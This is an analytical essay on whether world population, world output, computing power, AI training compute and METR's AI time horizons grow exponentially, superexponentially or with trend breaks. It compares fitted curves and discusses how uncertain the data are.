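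After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, 27 billion for 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. The formula's doomsday is now only weeks away, and the actual population is a little over 8 billion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites the United Nations' 2019 projections, in which even the high variant has growth slowing from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. The formula's close fit to two thousand years of data had given no sign that the growth rate was about to peak.

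### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had offered little more than a plausible story about coalitions. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism with two parts. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate of technology. Second, following Malthus, better technology feeds more people, and population grows until income per head returns to the level where births and deaths balance.

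In symbols, let A be the level of technology, p the population and g the research productivity of one person. The first part says that

A'/A = gp

With a fixed amount of land, output is Ap^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is then Ap^(α−1). If it stays constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

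p'/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population. This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1, so the population also reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer tested the prediction by regressing growth rates on population levels. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra half a percentage point of yearly growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. When he let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, he estimated that power at 1.03 over the full series, with a standard error of 0.08.

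A trend shared by two rising series is weak evidence of cause, so Kremer's comparison of isolated regions matters more. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have had more advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500, and they did. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and fire-making, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

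This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if research productivity is more than six times what the regressions imply, and even then it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre instead of the estimated 0.36. Kremer attributes some of this mismatch to poor data and differences in land quality, and accepts that his simple equations may be partly at fault.

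His fuller model includes the slowdown. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per head gradually rises as technological progress speeds up. Above some level of income, families have fewer children. Higher output then no longer leads to more people, and population growth falls while income growth can continue to rise. This is a good explanation of why the hyperbola ended, but it was published 25 years after population growth peaked, and the general model does not predict when the slowdown should begin.

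The turn was also hard to detect statistically. When Kremer weighted his observations by the length of the interval they covered, a standard test showed little evidence of a break in 1970, even with data up to 1990. The unweighted test did show a break. He believed the break was real mainly because he knew that rising income had caused it, whereas earlier slowdowns had come from wars and epidemics.

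### Gross world product

If richer families turn output into something other than children, total output might keep accelerating after population has stopped. Roodman therefore modelled gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. His equation for GWP, written Y, is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

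The first term is growth from reinvested output, where s is the rate of investment. The second is depreciation, with δ negative. The last adds random shocks of size σ, where dW is a random step over an instant of time. A shock changes Y and therefore all later growth, so a plague in one century can delay inventions in the next.

B, the feedback exponent minus one, sets how much faster a larger economy grows. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside shocks and depreciation, this means an economy ten times as large would grow about 3.5 times as fast.

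Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable, but it made little difference. Starting from the 2019 level, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability in the model that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. As Roodman says, his calculations leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. The 1960 estimate's range of ± 5.50 years leaves out the same uncertainty.

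The choice of data moves the date by up to two decades. With estimates back to one million BC, the median is 2060 if the series includes every year since 1950, and 2041 if it includes only about one year in ten. The 2060 fit also implies that, viewed from one million BC, humanity had a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Roodman suspects that one set of constants can't describe the time both before and after language evolved.

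The model appears to fit the historical data very well, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. It is less accurate when fitted only to the data before a given date and used to predict the next observation. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, and the four observations since 1990 were low relative to them. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

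Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human system is unstable and might spike, plunge or do both, not as a forecast of an infinite economy. He names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse. A reader in the forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* was less impressed by the paradox, arguing that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point and that Kremer had responded sensibly by changing his model.

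### Weak early data, and one curve or several eras

These results depend on guesses about the distant past. Hanson (2000) objected that the three oldest population figures in such series, which come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, were never peer reviewed and have no cited sources. Roodman replies that the newer alternatives may be no better, and that one of them seems to contain an arithmetic error of more than a factor of ten. His preferred fit avoids the problem by starting in 10,000 BC. Shifting all the estimates up and then down by their supposed margins of error, which are widest for the oldest, moved his median date only to 2043 and 2050, respectively.

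Kremer also replied that random errors in the population figures make his relationship harder to find, because an estimate that is too low makes the following growth look too fast. He got similar results from three other published series, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since Roodman points out that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. GWP doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because before 1500 it is largely the population series multiplied by an income per head that Roodman mostly interpolated from population.

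The shape of the curve is less certain than the long-run rise in growth rates. Hanson modelled world output as a sum of exponentials with different growth rates. As Roodman describes it, all of them were present from the start but took different lengths of time to become noticeable. Growth is nearly exponential within an era, such as farming or industry, and the growth rate rises when a faster-growing component becomes dominant. Hanson projected a next era with a doubling time of days. Roodman responds that an endless series of such eras would also lead to a singularity, so the two views differ less over the very long run than they appear to.

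The nineteenth-century observations favour at least one distinct step. Kremer found a break at 1800 in the data up to 1960, but not in the full series. He notes, as evidence for a continuous process, that growth was already rising with population in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industry had much effect there. The data for earlier periods are too sparse to distinguish steps from continuous change. His series has only five estimates between 10,000 and 2000 BC, and almost any smooth or stepped curve could pass near them.

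In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, output per head has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, as it would in an era of exponential growth. On Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047, world output grows by an average of 4.9% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by about 8.5% in 2026. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

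## Computing power: one accelerating curve or several exponentials

Estimates of ancient populations are too sparse to show whether growth rates rose smoothly or in steps. Computing has a shorter history but far better measurements, and people have a similar disagreement about the shape of its growth curve.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the usual example of growth at a constant rate, although the stated rate has changed twice. According to Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject, company co-founder Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. By late 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, thought the figure was "closer to every three years", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*.

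Those doubling times correspond to growth of 100%, 41% and 26% a year. If they are right, transistor counts have followed several exponentials, each slower than the last. But the three-year figure is only a rough estimate by one executive, Gelsinger, who seems to have meant manufacturing processes alone. He still expected a chip with a trillion transistors by 2030, partly by stacking layers of circuitry.

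### Kurzweil's double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the line bent upward. By his account, the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. He called this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

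Kurzweil's explanation starts with a series of S-curves, in which each way of building computers improves exponentially until it nears its limits and another takes over. He counted five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This explains why growth continues. But the growth rate within each S-curve falls as the technology matures, so the overall rate rises only if each new technology improves faster than the last. Kurzweil observed that this had happened, but S-curves alone don't explain why.

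For the speed-up he offered a small model. Better computers help engineers learn how to build better computers, which by itself gives ordinary exponential growth. He then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power. The growth rate of computing power is then proportional to spending, so it rises exponentially too. (The formula he printed for this model actually reduces to the slower curve e^(bt²), but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

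The curve he fitted to the data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The fitted curve's growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, doubling about every 57 years. In his model, spending on computing would therefore have grown only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, or about 1.2% a year. Actual spending almost certainly grew much faster, so the mechanism doesn't match the fit unless extra spending brought sharply diminishing returns.

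The fit is reasonable. It gives average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950, 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, and 1.3 years for the 1990s. Kurzweil's own summary uses three constant doubling times of 3 years, 2 years and about 1 year. A smooth curve and three straight segments describe his data about equally well.

### Six longer series

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, ran a statistical comparison on six series from a database that Koh and Magee had compiled. Three measured how much information a given volume can store, how fast a cable can carry it and how fast a machine can calculate. The other three measured the same functions relative to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that set records.

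Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these series, assuming constant growth rates and independent errors. Nagy and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Allowing for correlated errors matters because they can put several neighbouring points on the same side of the line, which can look like a bend in the trend.

One study compared four curves: a simple exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a hyperbola. It rejected the simple exponential for all six data series, in favour of either the hyperbola or the pair of exponentials. This is good evidence that growth rates were higher late in the record than early on.

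Choosing among the other three models was much harder. Nagy and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two joined exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential in four. But the differences were too small to rank the models reliably, and the estimated dates when the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

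Although the joined exponentials scored best, Nagy and colleagues distrusted them as a forecasting tool because a series that has changed its rate once might do so again. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that an analyst can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments begin and end. To limit this, they fitted the position of the break to the data.

### Four points and three forecasts

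Suppose a technology doubles every two years until year 6, and every year after that. Someone who measures it only in years 0, 4, 8 and 12 gets

1, 4, 32, 512

The growth factors of 4, 8 and 16 look like a steadily rising growth rate, and the smooth curve 2^(3t/8 + t²/32), with t in years, passes through all four points exactly. The hyperbola 1.06 × (18/(18 − t))^5.6 is within 11% of every point and would reach infinity in year 18.

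| Year | Two exponentials | Smooth curve | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 28.5 |
| 12 | 512 | 512 | 498 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 234,000 |
| 20 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | none (infinite at year 18) |

Four years after the last measurement, the smooth curve is twice as high as the two exponentials, and the hyperbola is nearly 30 times as high. After eight years, the smooth curve is eight times as high as the exponentials, and the hyperbola has no value.

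An extra measurement in year 6, at the break, would help. The true value there is 8, while the smooth curve gives 10.4 and the hyperbola 10.3. Measurements accurate to 5% could reveal that difference, but measurements that might be off by a factor of two could not. With data that noisy, waiting for later measurements may be the quickest way to tell the curves apart.

### Price-performance since 2001

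Kurzweil's formula is now 25 years old, so it can be checked against recent data. For the mid-2020s it implies that the computing power $1,000 buys should double every 10 or 11 months. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. That is slower than the rate Kurzweil reported for 2001, and much slower than the rate his curve predicts for today.

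Epoch's measure averages over all spending on AI chips, while Kurzweil plotted individual machines. Price-performance was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips, so three years may be too short to give a reliable rate.

Jurvetson's extension of Kurzweil's chart on steve.blog (2023) is more favorable to Kurzweil. Jurvetson still described the curve as a double exponential, but wrote that computing power per $1,000 had doubled every year for the past 35 years. On Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time should have fallen from about 1.4 years to 0.9 over that period. The formula's average of 1.1 years is close to Jurvetson's figure, so the level of the curve fits his data well. But a slower rate followed by 35 years at a constant one is a trend break rather than continuous acceleration.

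The result of Nagy and colleagues concerns the record up to their own time, so these figures don't overturn it. But the figures are evidence against extending the hyperbola, because its doubling time would have had to keep shrinking. A slowdown would also make the two joined exponentials poor forecasts, as Nagy and colleagues feared, because a third trend would have followed the second.

### AI training compute up to 2018

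Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A two-year doubling time would have given only a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* and its commentary first divided the years up to 2017 into four eras, according to how many processors researchers could use together. An addendum later extended the data back to 1959 and described two eras that meet in 2012, the first roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI aimed to estimate the newer points to within a factor of two or three and the older ones only to within a factor of ten.

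Orban preferred a continuous curve and later called the two-era reading naive, saying it treated the data as "a static picture with a single shift". He had reason to doubt it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only about 15 data points in OpenAI's original analysis, and with errors of that size a smooth curve could have passed near most of them. His definition of a jolt doesn't distinguish the two readings, since both straight segments satisfy it. The readings differ mainly in whether the doubling time should have stayed at 3.4 months after 2018 or kept shrinking.

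### AI training compute after 2018

The doubling time did not shrink steadily. Epoch's 2022 analysis of more than 120 models found that compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning took off, and about every six months from around 2010. A separate group of very large models, which appeared around 2015 and 2016, seemed to grow more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data. The table compares its results for frontier models (those among the ten largest by training compute when released) with OpenAI's figures and Epoch's current estimate for language models.

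| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | selected systems, 1959–2012 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| OpenAI | largest runs, 2012–2017 | about 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier models, 2010 to mid-2020 | 6.9× | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier models, 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

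The last three rows cover different sets of models, so the small differences between their growth rates may mean little. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the current rate, which overlaps the interval for the row above it. None of the later doubling times is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. Growth since 2020 looks roughly exponential.

GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵. That is a 170-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At OpenAI's earlier rate, training compute would have doubled more than twelve times over the same period. If Orban's "AI power" means training compute, the schedule he proposed in 2020, in which the doubling time fell to one month around 2022, would have produced more than 35 doublings.

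Epoch also compared curve shapes, much as Nagy and colleagues had done. For frontier models, the hyperbola fit worst, with a BIC of 276, against 239 for a simple exponential and 201 for an exponential with a single change of rate (lower is better). When Epoch refitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of the data, the hyperbola never beat the simple exponential, because the best-fitting change of rate, around 2018, was a slowdown.

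Growth looked faster in the earlier period partly because OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusual game-playing system that spent most of its training compute on simulated games. Epoch found that this system and its relative AlphaGo Master alone distorted the frontier trend, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. When Epoch excludes them, the slowdown is smaller but still present.

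Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models went through a similar catch-up. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but compute for those at the frontier grew only about fivefold a year after they caught up with other kinds of AI around 2020. A catch-up raises the growth rate for a while, and an analyst who sees only its beginning could easily mistake it for lasting superexponential growth.

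Orban's objection therefore fails as a forecast, though part of it survives as a point about the older data. Epoch found no shape that was reliably better than a simple exponential for all notable models since 2010, and it could not rule out some acceleration. It also noted that growth before 2010 was so much slower that the whole history might be a smooth acceleration. The early data can't show whether the change around 2010 took one year or ten. Whatever its shape, the rise in the growth rate did not continue after 2018. (Epoch does report a break upward in AI capability scores in 2024, but it still gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020.)

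Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The cost of training is rising about 3.5-fold a year, and chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows a little over fivefold a year, close to the observed rate. The product of these two steady exponentials is also exponential, and its growth rate will stay steady only as long as developers can keep raising their budgets at the same pace.

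The next break could be another slowdown. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to about 6.5. Developers could avoid this by adding chips faster than they do now.

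## METR's time horizons: whether the doubling time is shrinking

Training compute is an input to AI progress, so steady growth in compute doesn't show that the resulting systems are improving at a steady rate. METR's time horizon measures the systems themselves by the length of the tasks they can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of these horizons the most famous chart in AI. METR's published doubling times have become much shorter since its first report in March 2025. This could reflect superexponential growth, a single trend break, or errors in measuring the newest systems.

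### How METR calculates a horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find the length of a task, METR times skilled people doing it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI system attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

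METR fits a separate logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, β, sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes.

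METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. A lead author at METR considers this slope more important than any particular model's horizon.

### Three overlapping periods

The March 2025 report gave a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times, each measured from a different starting date.

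| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Three falling numbers like these could come from a single trend break rather than a doubling time that shrank in three stages, because the periods overlap and the models released since 2024 count in all three. Suppose models came out at a steady pace from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025, and horizons doubled every nine months until the start of 2024 and every three months afterwards. Straight lines fitted to METR's three periods would then give doubling times of 196, 110 and 91 days.

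If the doubling time instead shrank smoothly by about a third each year, from 29 months at the start of 2019 to two months at the end of 2025, the same three fits would give 196, 106 and 89 days. METR's middle figure of 131 days is longer than either idealised history predicts, so it counts about equally against both.

Periods that don't overlap are more informative. Lee lists rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The average doubling time between successive models is 6.3 months, then 3.7, then 3.0. This looks more like a break than a steady decline, because most of the drop is from the first period to the second, although the doubling time also fell slightly in the third.

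Estimates for the same years have also changed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since the start of 2024 was shorter than either figure. Newer models account for part of the difference, but METR had also changed its tasks, and it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old tasks.

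### How uncertain the newest horizons are

In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, a difference of 2.1 doublings. A trend that doubles every 89 days gains about 2.2 doublings a year on one that doubles every 196 days, so the two trends would take about eleven months to diverge by the width of the interval.

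The change in slope since 2024 is easier to establish than the horizon of any one model, because the gap between the two trends has had time to grow. If they had parted at the start of 2024, they would have been more than four doublings apart by November 2025, a ratio of about 19. It is much harder to tell whether the doubling time is still shrinking, because a trend that doubles every 89 days takes more than two and a half years to get 2.1 doublings ahead of one that doubles every 110 days.

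Some errors affect every model alike and partly cancel when models are compared. If the people METR timed were slower than typical engineers, for example, every task would look too long and every horizon would be too high by a similar percentage. On a logarithmic scale, that would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. Models also tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, so the METR author considers comparisons between models somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

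METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly and ignores people's failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the effect of both choices. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

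Errors that grow with task length don't cancel out, because they mainly affect the newest models. METR has only estimated times for most of its longer tasks, and a METR researcher passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR also suspects that many of its longest tasks are shorter than recorded, since the largest values in noisy data are usually too high. One rough correction lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

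Even the larger correction would leave most of the change in slope. Lowering the horizons at the end of a two-year trend by 30%, while leaving those at the start unchanged, would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 95 days. Lowering them by 60% would lengthen it to about 106 days. There may also be an error in the other direction, because METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short by ordinary standards, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's.

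Horizon estimates become less certain as a model nears the upper limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Applying that interval to the last step in Lee's list, while keeping GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours, gives a doubling time between about six weeks and about seven months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded that the forecasts she made that January were much too conservative.

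A few tasks can move the estimate a long way. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference came from a handful of AI research tasks, one of which Opus 4.5 had never completed and Opus 4.6 completed every time. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A mistake in METR's fitting procedure had also flattened the curves, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That correction hardly affects the trend, since a 20% reduction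 at the end of two years of growth would lengthen an 89-day doubling time only to about 93 days.

A doubling of the time horizon may represent a larger gain in ability at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

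This could make progress look too fast while frontier models were passing through the easy stretch, which by Lee's figures was mainly in 2023 and 2024. It can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. From o1 onwards, frontier models had horizons above 30 minutes, where each doubling should have been harder, yet their horizons still doubled every three or four months.

On 20 November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of difficult tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This extends the scale, but the human times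 for the longer tasks are still estimates, which is one of the scale's main weaknesses.

Newsroom America describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Continued exponential growth would fit a trend break better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking, but newspapers often use "exponential" for any rapid growth, so the word is weak evidence.

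If horizons did start growing faster in 2024, reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. In this method, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Developers have used it to make large gains in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks can be checked by a computer. Early in 2026 one observer expected horizons to return to a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

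### The hyperbola on LessWrong

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, a writer on the forum LessWrong tried fitting a curve that reaches infinity:

H = C/(t_S − t)^q

H is the time horizon and t_S is the date at which it becomes infinite. With q equal to 1, this is almost exactly the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population. Its mean squared error was about a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q fit even better. The writer preferred low values because similar exponents in physics are usually near 1. He also wanted the horizon to go from one month to infinity within a few months, which ruled out values above 3.

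The middle column below gives the dates from his fits. The last column gives each curve's doubling time in early August 2025, calculated from the fits as ln 2 divided by the growth rate at that time.

| Curve | Infinite horizon | ln 2 / growth rate, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 6 November 2025 | 2.1 months |
| q = 2 | 6 May 2026 | 3.1 months |
| q = 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.5 months |
| q = 5 | 11 December 2027 | 3.9 months |
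| exponential | never | 4.5 months |

Another reader found the comparison invalid. The writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in minutes but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then judged both by their squared errors in minutes. On that scale, predicting 150 minutes for a 120-minute horizon adds 900 to the total, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute horizon adds only 16. On a logarithmic scale, the second miss counts almost ten times as much as the first. The exponential therefore fit the largest horizons less closely, and it lost the comparison because errors on those horizons dominated the total.

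The reader fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola and got a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q equal to 2. Both curves have two adjustable constants once q is fixed, so neither was more flexible. The original writer accepted the correction and added a notice to his post.

His own results had suggested this, since he reported that the fit kept improving until q reached about 40. When q is large and t_S is far away, the growth rate q/(t_S − t) hardly changes over the period of the data, so the curve is nearly exponential. The table shows the start of this approach to an exponential. The dates for q equal to 1, 2 and 3 had also passed by METR's November 2026 update, in which frontier models still failed some tasks.

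### Four curves with the same fit

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a more careful comparison using item response theory, a method for analysing exams. The method gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates both together from the passes and failures. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. The time horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line, and superexponentially if ability curves upward.

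The reanalysis tried four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic that curves upward, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching long horizons. The dates shown here are for 50% success, with 95% ranges.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
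|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the model's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law bent upward, which is some evidence against a slowdown, although the S-curve also fit the data.

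These results come from the newer models in METR's January data. Adding the models back to 2019 brought in a visible kink that a single smooth trend struggled to follow. Two straight lines with a break would be the obvious alternative, and the reanalysis notes that a break around the time of o1 looks better on METR's original chart than one straight line does. But it did not fit that curve. Its four-way tie leaves out the explanation that competes most directly with a steadily rising growth rate. (Epoch AI has compared a larger set of curves on the same data.)

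### Why an infinite horizon might come eventually

Another argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on the current trend. An AI system at least as reliable as skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential is finite at every date, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The METR author calls this a good argument.

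The strength of this argument depends on how "horizon" is defined. METR's horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. People fail at long projects too, and if they fail at more than half of those above some length, an AI system as reliable as people would have a finite 50% horizon. A human-relative horizon avoids this problem because it is defined as the length of the longest task at which the system does at least as well as people.

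An invented example shows how far apart the two can move. Suppose people's success follows METR's curve with h at 100 hours and β at 0.4, so that it declines quite gently. An AI system improves in four stages:

| AI's 50% horizon | AI's β | Task length at which people overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 0.60 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 hours | 0.50 | 100 hours |
| 150 hours | 0.45 | about 3,800 hours |
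| 200 hours | 0.40 | none |

The human-relative horizon rises from a day and a half of work to almost two years and then to infinity. METR's horizon rises by 50 hours at each stage, which is slower than exponential. The argument is therefore sound for the human-relative measure, but it applies to METR's series only if people succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length.

It also gives no date for when growth would become superexponential. A horizon could grow exponentially for nineteen years and superexponentially only in the twentieth, as AI systems approached human reliability. The METR author says there is little data on exactly how superexponential future growth will be, although forecasts based on horizons are highly sensitive to it.

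Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. At the time of those remarks, every task in METR's suite was self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR could not determine which meaning was right from its measurements, because none of its tasks involved repeated interaction with a person.

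### Horizons on real research work

Ramez Naam (2026) examines the gap between test tasks and ordinary work in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique published on the day of METR's November update. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their staff's use of AI to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

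He projected METR's 80% horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. A five-point rise in the index had accompanied roughly one doubling of the horizon. The projection was 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. Part of the gap is a difference in units, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the exact subject might finish up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the projection three or four times as high as his figures.

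METR had already conceded much of this point. It wrote that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

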